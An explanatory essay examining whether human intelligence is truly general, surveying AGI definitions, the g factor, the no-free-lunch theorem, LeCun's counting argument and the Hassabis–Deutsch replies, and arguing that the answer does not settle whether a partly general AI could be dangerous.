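# Whether human intelligence is general, and whether a partly general AI could be dangerous

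## The two questions and the meanings of "general"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can handle a wide range of problems instead of a single kind. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997 for machines that could do almost any part of an operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026). Most people who have used the term since have taken humans as the model. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) calls humans "the only existing example of general intelligence".

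Some researchers reject the model. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that human intelligence is "not general in any meaningful way". According to the paper, evolution fitted people to the tasks that mattered for survival, and people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, is a co-author. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already objected in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing two meanings of "general".

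Whether human intelligence is general is a separate question from whether an AI with real gaps in its abilities could threaten humanity. People connect the two because many warnings about AI use the term AGI. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023) notes that some people use the term to mark the point at which extreme risks begin. If even humans are not general, AGI can seem like an incoherent idea, and warnings about it can seem to refer to nothing.

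That last step needs its own argument, showing that an AI becomes dangerous only through the kind of generality that humans turn out to lack. Human intelligence, general or not, was enough to build rockets, centrifuges and cities, and a machine with the same abilities would be no weaker if we didn't call it general. *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI and human extinction, argues roughly this, saying that its warnings do not depend on whether a given system is "really" general. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves write that AI need not be general to be powerful. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that an AI could be a national security concern even if it doesn't count as AGI because it cannot fold clothes or drive a car. These points do not establish that a partly general AI would be dangerous,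 but they do mean that deciding whether human intelligence is general would not settle the question.

### Four meanings of the word

People in this dispute use "general" in at least four senses, and how general a person is depends on the sense. An educated adult who has never been on a boat and signs up for a sailing course can illustrate the differences.

"General" can mean success at every computable task, where a computable task is one that a computer program could in principle set and score. There are infinitely many such tasks, and most are unlike anything people do, so no human is general in this sense. After the sailing course, our sailor can do one more of them but still fails at nearly all the others.

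"General" can also mean able to learn any task, given time. A student who cannot steer a boat into the wind before a sailing course can do it some weeks later. This is some evidence that human intelligence is general, since evolution did not prepare our brains for sailing, but it is only one task and the claim covers all of them. Whether people can learn a task also depends heavily on how much time, memory and practice they are allowed. Goldfeder and colleagues observe that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player in history, is still far worse than ordinary chess software.

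A third meaning of "general" is having the range of an educated adult, and by this standard the sailing course hardly matters. Most educated adults cannot sail, so the student meets the standard before the first lesson, and an AI would not need to sail either. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the limbs and sensors. The mental work that sailing draws on, such as remembering a procedure or planning a route, would still count. Humans meet this standard by construction, which is why Goldfeder and colleagues call the reasoning circular. It defines generality in human terms and then uses humans as the paradigm.

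Finally, "general" can mean broad compared with other animals. Beavers build dams and bees build hives by instinct. Humans have no instinct for sailing, but they can learn it, and they can learn to build dams too. The sailing student is very general in this sense, even without sailing perfectly or being able to learn everything. This kind of breadth comes in degrees and is uneven across tasks. People learn to walk far more easily than they learn calculus, although calculus is much easier than walking for a machine.

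When people talk past each other, it is often because they move between the extremes of this list. It is remarkable that humans send probes to other planets while their closest primate relatives do nothing similar, even if no mind succeeds at every computable task and minds differ only by degree in how many problems they can solve.

### Where the definitions of AGI fall

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI along two axes. The first is whether the AI can *do* tasks from the start or can *learn* to do them. The second is the scope of the tasks: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do.

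Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, traces the split between doing and learning to the early decades of AI. Marvin Minsky defined the field by tasks that would require intelligence if people did them, while John McCarthy cared more about machines that could handle tasks they had never seen. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, ask whether a young child, who learns quickly but can do very little, is less intelligent than an adult. They answer that it depends on the time scale.

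With the Charter in which OpenAI sets out its mission, these works supply five definitions that sit in quite different places.

| Definition | What an AI must do | Doing or learning | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Achieve goals across all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more | Doing, though learning raises the score | Anything |
| Chollet | Turn limited knowledge and practice into new skills efficiently | Learning | What humans can do |
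| Morris and colleagues | At the "Competent" level, match the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks | Doing, but learning new skills is one of the tasks | What humans can do |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition | Doing, with some tests of learning | What humans can do |
| OpenAI Charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Doing | What humans do that is important |

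Legg and Hutter offer the only one of the five that makes no reference to people. They imagine an agent that takes actions in an environment and receives observations and rewards in return. The environment might be a chess game, a guessing game with coins, or anything else that a program could describe. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every computable environment μ whose rewards add up to no more than 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight in the sum.

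The formula has some odd consequences. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score, because it earns a high reward in one fairly complex environment and little anywhere else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher. As for people, Legg and Hutter thought that much of the brain is "quite specialised" for handling signals from human senses, and that humans might not score far above some learning algorithms. They added that nobody could know without experiments. (They did not call human intelligence "far too limited", as Goldfeder and colleagues report. In the original, those words describe the habit of calling a machine intelligent only when it resembles us.)

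Goldfeder and colleagues place this definition on the doing side and call it infeasible because no finite system could be strong across such a vast set of environments. Both judgments seem too hasty. The agent isn't told which environment it is in, so a fast learner collects more reward than a slow one. The formula also gives each agent a score, and only the maximum is unattainable, because it belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run.

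Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice on unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. Skill alone proves little, because developers can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. The measure depends on the chosen scope. Chollet recommends the human scope and says that humans are general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues call limited generality a contradiction in terms, though their own proposal is close to his.

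The two definitions built on comparison with adults treat AI with gaps differently. Morris and colleagues grade systems on performance and generality, and ask for a given level of performance on *most* tasks. So a system could be a "Competent AGI" with some lasting weaknesses, as long as it can learn new skills. Hendrycks and colleagues weight their ten areas equally and require a score of 100% for AGI. An AI that was perfect in nine areas but could not store any new long-term memories would score 90% and not qualify. A system with gaps might therefore be an AGI under the first definition but not the second. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the broader point that a verdict on a system depends on the family of definitions one picks.

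OpenAI's Charter defines AGI more practically, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which again allows for gaps in ability. Morris and colleagues object that some marks of intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may not have a clear economic value. OpenAI has since used the term more loosely. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) repeats the company's mission of making AGI benefit humanity but does not define AGI. Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that by September OpenAI was suggesting that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its model Astra. He noted that AGI had arrived years before by some older definitions.

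Goldfeder and colleagues would drop the term "AGI". Their main objection to the human-centred definitions is that they are inconsistent, because they describe something limited and call it general. This objection is about the label, and the definition that Hendrycks and colleagues give would lose nothing if "general" were replaced with "as broad as an educated adult". The reply is that the name of a whole field's goal matters, because a bad name can hide how to reach the goal or make it too narrow. Those are fair reasons to care about the name, but neither bears on danger. The proposed replacement, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", could learn to exceed humans at any task they can do and at useful tasks they can't, so anyone who worried about AGI would hardly worry less about it.

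### General, human-level and superintelligent

To challenge the idea that an educated person is general, Goldfeder and colleagues suggest asking one to play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The person would fail, but that failure reflects their level of skill, which is separate from the breadth of what they can do. They can still learn the rules of chess and write a tune.

Musser contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word), which were general but barely articulate. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is also superhuman but narrow, according to the levels from Morris and colleagues' scheme reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024).

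A mind could be general and still weaker than a human one, though this is easy to overlook because humans are the only clear case of broad intelligence we know. Evolution also made people good at running, throwing and outwitting one another, and an AI could lack those abilities and still learn across many domains. An AI might also be broader than we are. People program computers with brains that evolved for quite different work, so an AI that could build itself specialised machinery for programming might be broader than us as well as better at programming.

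Another problem with "human-level" is that its meaning depends on which humans the system is compared with. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of written English would exclude people who cannot read English. Burnell and colleagues prefer a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. An AI could beat the median of that sample at some task but fall well short of people who have the relevant skill.

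Superintelligence is a much higher standard. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* distinguishes it from superhuman AI, which is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals but may still lose to them at a few tasks. Neither individuals nor real-world groups can compete with a superintelligent AI in any practically important domain. Many people now conflate these ideas. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists one definition on which AGI arrives when an AI performs "all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans". By that standard no human has general intelligence, since nobody is better than the smartest humans at everything.

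### The *g* factor

Psychologists use "general" in their own sense, which is easy to confuse with its meaning in the AI debate. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that this debate has made little reference to research on human intelligence tests.

In the early twentieth century Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. In his data the correlation between marks in French and English was 0.67. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so English marks accounted for about 45% of the variation in French marks. Spearman could combine results from all the tests into a single score that correlated even more strongly with French marks, at 0.88. Psychologists call the factor behind such a score *g*.

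*g* measures differences between people. If everyone had the same abilities, test scores would not vary and there would be no *g*, yet our species could learn just as wide a range of things. Two people's scores may help predict which of them will do better at university, but they are of very little use for explaining what separates both of them from a chimpanzee. Hendrycks and colleagues take the ten areas of their "AGI score" from the same tradition of testing, but they add up a machine's results across those areas, whereas *g* comes from the way results vary together across many people.

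*g* also cannot show that human intelligence is universal. Chollet notes that intelligence tests contain only tasks that humans can perform, so they provide no data on tasks that no human can do. He compares *g* with physical fitness. Across enough people, results in sprinting, swimming and basketball throws will correlate, which gives a "general" factor for the body, but even the fittest person would be helpless on the surface of Venus. Still, bodies that evolved for running on the African savanna can climb Everest and swim the Channel. Chollet thinks human minds are similarly useful far beyond the problems that shaped them, but unsuited to most conceivable problems.

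## Mathematical arguments that no mind is general

No human succeeds at every computable task, but some researchers think mathematics supports a stronger conclusion: that general intelligence is impossible, or that human intelligence is hardly general at all. They rely mainly on two arguments. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that no way of learning beats any other when averaged over all possible problems, and a calculation by LeCun suggests that the brain can handle almost none of the patterns its eyes could receive. The mathematics is sound in both cases, but its implications for people depend on whether it makes sense to measure a mind against all possible problems.

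### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s, interest grew in search methods that would work on almost any problem. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved that any two search methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems. The methods they considered try one option after another, learn the score of each, and look for a high one. A problem, in their sense, is one way of assigning scores to all the options. They assumed that the options and the possible scores are finite in number, so the number of problems is also finite, though enormous.

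Surprisingly, on average across all possible landscapes, a method that always steps uphill is no better at finding the highest point than one that always steps downhill or one that picks points at random. In most possible landscapes, the height of one point gives no clue to the height of the next, so a method can't use the heights it has already found to choose where to look.

Wolpert had proved a similar theorem in 1996 about learning from examples. In a small case that illustrates it, a learner sees the first two bits of a three-bit sequence and has to guess the third. Four of the eight possible sequences are constant or alternating (000, 111, 010 and 101), and the other four are 001, 011, 100 and 110.

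| Rule for guessing the third bit | Right on the constant or alternating four | Right on the other four | Right on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first bit | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Opposite of the first bit | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Same as the second bit | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Always 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Every rule for guessing the third bit is right half the time. Whatever the first two bits are, two sequences remain, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, so any guess is right for one and wrong for the other. Likewise, with longer sequences, someone who starts out thinking every sequence is equally likely has no more reason to expect a zero than a one, even after seeing a thousand zeros in a row.

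But the rule "same as the first bit" is always right in a world that produces only constant and alternating sequences. The four sequences on which it fails never occur in that world.

### Chollet's use of the theorem and Yudkowsky's reply

People have used the theorem to argue against general intelligence for about twenty years. In 2007, Legg and Hutter replied to Edmonds, who had made a version of the argument. The best-known version is in Chollet's 2017 essay against the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI rapidly improves itself far beyond the human level. Chollet wrote that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence" and that the theorem establishes this as a fact. He concluded that intelligence only makes sense relative to a specific problem, and that humans are specialised in being human, just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses.

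Yudkowsky answered that December in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He accepted the theorem but denied that it mattered here. The theorem gives every possible problem equal weight, and nearly all possible problems are noise, whereas the problems in our world are a small and orderly subset. People can work on the Moon, although evolution never prepared them for it, because the Moon has enough in common with the Earth. Electrons, for example, have the same charge there today as they had on Earth yesterday. A human would be helpless in a universe where the future had nothing to do with the past, and Yudkowsky agreed that in this sense "We aren't absolutely general". He also quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called the theorem trivial and thought that citing it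 to show the limits of AI was "not a promising sign".

Yudkowsky then used coin flips to show how one learner can be more general than another even though none is good everywhere. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and bad for most others. Laplace's rule of succession learns the bias instead. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of

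(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

on the next flip, so four heads and no tails give 5/6. After a couple of hundred flips of the 73% coin, it does about as well as the rule built for that coin, and it can also cope with a coin that lands heads 7% of the time.

Laplace's rule still misses any pattern in the order of the flips. If the flips keep repeating heads, tails, tails, the rule settles on a one-third chance of heads, while a person soon predicts every flip. Solomonoff induction would go further than a person. It considers every program that could have produced the flips so far and gives shorter programs more weight. No real computer could run this idealised method, but it would eventually find any pattern that a reasonably short program can generate.

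All of these methods are compatible with the theorem, because each one does badly somewhere, though the disadvantage is small. If the coin is fair, someone who looks for patterns guesses right half the time, the same as everybody else. Looking for patterns is worse than not looking only in worlds that punish it, and Legg and Hutter describe one. A questioner points to a series of ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or No?" each time. Players who answer yes get the note, so any intelligent player soon says yes every time. But the players don't know that anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round will be shot. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and live. It would be odd to conclude that this player is just as intelligent as the others.

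AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, replies that AGI only has to perform well in our universe. This seems right as an answer to Chollet's essay. It is also compatible with the definition he published two years later, which measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns over a stated scope of tasks, and so allows one learner to be better than another within that scope.

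### Is the world orderly in the right way?

However, Wolpert and Macready had pointed out a gap in this reply twenty years earlier. They agreed that nobody faces all possible problems equally often, but warned that structure alone does not justify any particular method, because the method has to match the structure. In the three-bit example, a world that produced only 001, 011, 100 and 110 would be just as regular as one that produced only constant and alternating sequences, since the third bit would always be the opposite of the first. The rule "same as the first bit" would always fail in that world. Wolpert and Macready found that similar theorems hold even when one averages over kinds of structure instead of over single problems.

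So the world's problems have to be orderly, and they also have to share some kind of order that a single learner can expect in advance. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that they do share such an order, which is simplicity.

Their measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a piece of data. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them. A typical random string has no description much shorter than itself. At most about one string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more, so a data set picked at random from all possible data sets will almost certainly be one that no method could learn.

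Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks to sort images and rows of tables from real data sets into categories, then used the trained networks to compress the correct answers. On most of the data sets, the compressed answers took up much less space than random answers would need, even after counting the size of the network.

The researchers also tested convolutional networks, which are designed for pictures on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. They took tables of data from unrelated fields, such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, and turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column. Neighbouring columns in a table may be unrelated, so the networks' main assumption didn't help. The networks still performed well, and their bias towards simple solutions accounted for almost all of that success.

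Language models have the same preference. The researchers generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probabilities to sequences that needed longer formulas, and its larger versions favoured simple sequences more strongly than its smaller ones. Even a model with random settings, which had never seen any text, tended to produce simple sequences, so the preference does not come only from training on human writing.

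Even if every problem needs its own specialised learner, chosen by an expert, the expert and the chosen learner together form one broad learner. Goldblum and colleagues show that a machine could in principle make the choice. If it tested 100 million candidate models on 20,000 examples and kept the best, that model's error rate on new examples would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate in the test.

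Goldblum and colleagues say the no-free-lunch theorems are "not directly" relevant to building real models, and their experiments support this. One reservation is that a simple pattern may still be impossible to learn. A good cipher is a short program, yet its output looks like noise to anyone without the key. Goldblum and colleagues also note that transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, fail at some simple problems with a recursive structure because they do only a limited amount of computation on each input.

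The other reservation is that people chose the data. Every data set in these experiments exists because somebody thought it worth recording, and we may record mostly the kinds of order we can see. LeCun has raised a similar possibility using the example of a gas. We describe a gas by its pressure, volume and temperature, which give a tiny part of the information about its molecules' positions and motions, and we treat the rest as heat. LeCun thinks the rest might contain strong structure that our brains cannot perceive. He gives no example, and it's hard to see how he could, but tests on data that people collected cannot rule this out.

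In the newest use of the theorem, Goldfeder and colleagues argue against any definition of AGI that covers everything computable. They also argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will beat it. This assumes that every task needs its own share of energy, but tasks overlap, and someone who has learned to read doesn't have to learn again for each new book. The theorem itself doesn't favour specialists either. Averaged over all possible problems, a chess engine does exactly as well as a person, and both do as well as random guessing. Specialised systems may well do better on the problems people care about, but showing this would take evidence from those problems.

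### LeCun's counting argument

Yann LeCun gave a different argument in a 2019 interview on the *AI Podcast*. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose for simplicity that each fibre is either on or off at any moment. Then one eye can send 2^1,000,000 different patterns. If the brain has to learn to recognise some of them, answering yes to those and no to all the others, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible yes-or-no functions it might have to learn.

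With two fibres there are four patterns. Each can get a yes or a no, which makes 2^4, or 16, functions. With ten fibres there are 1,024 patterns and 2^1,024 functions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. With a million fibres there are 2^(2^1,000,000) functions. The transcript of the interview gives 2^1,000,000, but this is the number of patterns, and the correct figure makes the share that the visual cortex can compute far smaller. LeCun says that the visual cortex can compute only a "tiny sliver" of these functions, and that people are therefore "ridiculously specialized".

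In December 2025 he restated the argument with an estimate for the whole brain. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each stores 32 bits, the brain stores 3.2 × 10^15 bits and has at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) possible settings. Each setting can compute at most one of the functions. Since 2^1,000,000 has 301,030 digits and 3.2 × 10^15 has 16, the share of functions that a brain could compute is effectively zero.

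The calculation is correct, but it gives much the same result for any other system. Seth Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* estimates that the universe could store about 10^90 bits if every particle in it served as memory, or about 10^120 if gravity can store information as well. Storing an arbitrary yes-or-no function takes one bit for each pattern, so we can use these figures to calculate how many fibres each system could handle.

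| System | Storage in bits | Largest number of fibres for which it could store any yes-or-no function |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain, on LeCun's figures | 3.2 × 10^15 | 51 |
| Chess program with a petabyte of stored positions | 8 × 10^15 | 52 |
| All matter and energy in the universe | about 10^90 | about 300 |
| The same, with gravity | about 10^120 | about 400 |
| What LeCun's argument asks for | about 10^301,030 | 1,000,000 |

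A computer made of the entire universe could not store an arbitrary function of a black-and-white picture much larger than 20 pixels by 20, so by this standard it too would be ridiculously specialised. Because the argument measures storage rather than breadth, it also ranks a chess program with enough memory slightly above a person, even though the program can only play chess.

Nearly all of the missing functions are lists of yeses and noes with no pattern, the same noise that makes up most of the problems covered by the no-free-lunch theorem. Testing anybody on a typical one would take an answer key with about 10^301,030 entries, which is more than the universe could hold, so no one could set such a task, let alone need to solve it.

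Hassabis says that brains can in principle learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues respond by repeating the counting argument in words, writing that under real limits of time, memory and attention "we handle only a tiny sliver of possible problems". People surely have blind spots, but the count does not show how many of them matter.

### Assumptions and head starts

LeCun gives a better argument in his interview, one that needs no large numbers. He imagines a surgeon cutting a baby's optic nerve and reconnecting the fibres in a random but fixed order. All the information from the eye would still reach the brain. But cells in the visual cortex connect mostly to their neighbours, which suits a world where nearby points tend to belong to the same object. After the operation, signals from nearby points would arrive far apart. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as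 well as other people.

Nobody has done this experiment, but the prediction is plausible, and someone could actually set the task. A list of where each fibre now goes would take up only two or three megabytes. If LeCun is right, the visual cortex depends on an assumption about the world and works badly when that assumption is false.

Both mathematical arguments establish only that every learner, human or AI, needs assumptions and won't do well where those assumptions don't fit.

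Such an assumption limits a learner more if experience can't overturn it. Yudkowsky makes this distinction in MIRI's reply when he discusses Chollet's question of what would happen to a human brain in the body of an octopus. The parts of the brain that control movement might resemble the rule that always gives heads a 73% chance, in which case they could never adapt to eight arms. Or they might resemble Laplace's rule if it started as though it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. That rule also begins by giving heads a 73% chance, but after a thousand flips of a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, its estimate falls to about 13%, and it keeps falling with more flips.

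A person also has more than one way to learn. Yudkowsky expects that people would learn to operate an octopus-like robot from a control panel, as they learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, even if their motor cortex could never do it directly. A scientist with recordings and a computer could probably also work out which fibres in the scrambled nerve belonged side by side, because fibres from neighbouring points would tend to switch on together. A person might solve the problem this way even if their visual cortex could not. LeCun's thought experiment is therefore good evidence that one part of the brain is specialised, but weaker evidence about human intelligence as a whole.

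### Giving simple worlds more weight

If all learners have the same average score when every problem counts equally, one could give some problems more weight. Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence does this by halving an environment's weight for each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. An environment that needs a 20-bit program therefore counts about a thousandth as much as one that needs a 10-bit program.

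The reason for favouring simple environments is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with an intelligence test question that asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Almost everyone says 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, and it gives 58 for the fifth. Both answers fit the evidence equally well, so 10 is better only because we prefer the simpler explanation.

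Such weights break the tie between rules for predicting the three-bit sequences. Suppose, for illustration, that each constant or alternating sequence has a 3-bit description and each of the others a 5-bit description. The weights are then 1/8 and 1/32. The rule "same as the first bit" now gets 80% of the available score, and the opposite rule gets 20%. This difference is why Legg and Hutter say the no-free-lunch theorem does not apply to their measure. They could not have used equal weights in any case, since there are infinitely many environments. They allowed that some more general theorem of the same kind might limit all computable agents, but they knew of none.

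No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment, which is a practical drawback. Legg and Hutter suggested replacing it with a computable measure that also counts a program's running time.

A deeper objection is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, or in the mathematical setting, on the "reference machine" that runs it. On a different machine, the constant and alternating sequences in the made-up example could have the 5-bit descriptions and the others the 3-bit ones. The rule "same as the first bit" would then score 20%.

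Legg and Hutter thought the choice of reference machine mattered little. Any reference machine can imitate any other with a translation program, so changing machines lengthens a description by at most the length of the translator, which should be short for reasonable machines. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a translator of only 10 bits can change that weight by a factor of about a thousand.

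Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a bad choice of reference machine can make even AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible universal intelligence, perform badly. They imagined an environment that behaves normally as long as an agent follows some fixed policy, but never rewards it again once it departs from that policy. They then built a reference machine on which this environment has a very short description, so that it gets a large weight. On this machine, AIXI follows the policy for as long as the policy promises a modest reward, because it expects any departure to end its rewards permanently. If the policy is a bad one, this version of AIXI scores close to the minimum when its intelligence is measured on an ordinary machine.

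A bad choice of reference machine can distort the scoring as well as the agent. For any computable policy, including "do nothing", there is a reference machine on which it scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Their machines are obviously contrived, but nobody has found a rule that excludes them. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily machines imitate one another, and found that the method gives no stable answer. A rule could require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but it would then need a way to choose the standard, and it might not exclude much. If the dogmatic agent's threshold for a "modest reward" is a thousandth of the maximum, 10 extra bits are enough to run the ordinary machine on the rigged one.

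The choice of machine matters much less for a learner that only makes predictions. Changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes to Solomonoff induction, because it receives the actual outcome after every prediction and can correct itself. An agent that acts may never discover that it was wrong about an action if it never tries it.

The formula therefore cannot determine how general people are until someone decides which environments count as simple. Deep Blue gets its very low score on machines where chess takes a longer program than many easier games, but it could score near the top on a machine built to favour chess.

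## The argument that people can in principle learn anything computable

In December 2025, Hassabis replied to LeCun on X that he was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Unlike the counting argument, which is about what a brain can store, Hassabis's reply is about what a brain could do with unlimited time and somewhere to write things down.

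Hassabis argued that a general system "in the Turing Machine sense" can in principle learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and large AI models as "approximate Turing Machines". He also accepted one lesson of the no-free-lunch theorem, that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from.

### Following rules on paper

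A Turing machine is an imaginary device that Alan Turing described in 1936, with a clerk doing sums by hand as his model. The clerk has a long strip of squared paper, a pencil and a short list of rules. At each step the clerk looks at one square, finds the rule that applies, writes a symbol and moves one square left or right. These rules, for example, add one to a number in binary:

- Start at the right-hand digit.
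- If the digit is 1, change it to 0, move one square left and look again.
- If the digit is 0 or the square is blank, write 1 and stop.

Given 1011, which is eleven in binary, the clerk changes the last two digits to 0 and the digit before them to 1. The result is 1100, or twelve, but the clerk doesn't need to know that these are numbers.

Turing also found that one fixed list of rules is enough for every computation. The list gives instructions for reading a second list off the paper and carrying it out, so a clerk who can follow the first list can run any program written down. A system that can do this is Turing-complete. Even a very simple system can be Turing-complete. Rule 110, for example, has only eight rules, each of which gives the new colour of a square from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Anyone who can colour in squares without making mistakes could therefore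 run a chess program, given enough paper.

The argument depends on the person having paper to write on. A brain has limited memory, so on its own it is not Turing-complete. Strictly speaking, neither is any computer ever built. The blogger niplav (2024) makes this point and adds that a tulip could run programs too, if someone arranged its surroundings so that it knocked over the right things as it grew. The surroundings would have to be arranged far more exactly than a desk and a stack of paper, but niplav regards that as a difference of degree.

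### LeCun's answer

LeCun granted that a properly trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper is Turing-complete, but objected that such a person would be terribly inefficient at most computations. Real minds have limited time and memory, so in his view efficiency is what counts.

A person would be extremely slow at carrying out a computer's steps by hand. Suppose a computer does 10^15 steps a second, roughly what one high-end AI chip can do, and a person does one step a second without sleeping. The person would need about 32 million years to repeat one second of the computer's work. GPT-3 does roughly 350 billion multiplications and additions to produce each word, so even at one a second, a person would need about 11,000 years per word.

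Brains can compute quickly, though. If each of the 10^14 synapses in LeCun's estimate passes on a signal about once a second, a brain performs about 10^14 small operations every second. Most of that activity is for things like seeing and moving, and a person can't use it for a calculation on paper. I think this is the best form of LeCun's point, because it explains why the same brain can recognise a face at a glance but take half a minute to multiply two three-digit numbers.

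David Deutsch, a physicist who pioneered the theory of quantum computing, argues that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use it to speed up their own thinking. Computers do let people run programs faster. A meteorologist with a supercomputer doesn't have to wait millions of years for a forecast, but somebody first had to work out what the supercomputer should do.

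### From running a program to finding one

Hassabis wrote about *learning* anything computable, and Turing's clerk does not have to learn anything except how to follow rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, the methods that Turing set out to describe are those that demand "no insight or ingenuity" from the person who carries them out. A clerk who ran a translation program by hand could produce good French without knowing any. (In 1980 the philosopher John Searle told a similar story about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook.)

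The clerk could also find programs without insight, by listing every possible program in order of length, running each for a few steps in turn, and keeping the first one that reproduces the data. If a short enough program exists, the clerk will eventually reach it. But there are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits, the length of a dozen typed characters. Even the fast computer, testing one program at every step, would need about 40 million years to try them all, so people evidently make discoveries some other way.

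Taken literally, the claim that a Turing machine with unlimited time could learn anything computable is also false. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence from the bits so far, a second program can run the first and output the opposite of each prediction. The second program's sequence is computable, but the first program gets every bit wrong. Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind in 1963. If brains are approximate Turing machines, such a sequence exists for each person.

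This only slightly weakens Hassabis's position. The sequence that a learner cannot learn takes more computation than the learner itself, so a learner with more time could learn it, though there would then be another sequence that this learner could not learn. Hassabis could say that people can learn anything that takes less computation than they have available, but that brings back the limits on time and memory that LeCun raised.

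### Universal explainers

Deutsch makes a stronger claim than Hassabis. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that AIs could never be fundamentally more intelligent than people. The hardware half of his argument is that brains are Turing-complete, so they differ from other computers only in speed and memory. The software half is that people are "universal explainers", who guess at explanations, criticise the guesses and keep the ones that survive. Deutsch sees no limit to what this process could explain.

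David Deutsch believes that universality tends to arrive in a jump. A writing system with a sign for each word needs a new sign for every new word, but an alphabet can spell words that nobody has thought of yet. If explanation works the same way, a mind either has the whole ability or lacks it. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* quotes him as saying that "there can be only one type of person". On this view, an AI could come up with explanations faster than we do, but it could not have explanations that we are incapable of understanding.

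*David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* derives this from the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can carry out any method that a person could follow by rote. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the thesis is about methods that somebody already has, and explaining something new requires an idea that nobody has yet. Deutsch seems to see this gap. In his 2012 essay *Creative blocks*, he wrote that what sets human brains apart "cannot be specified" in the way other attributes of computer programs can. He also complained that research on AGI had made no progress in six decades. Computers had been Turing-complete for nearly all of that time.

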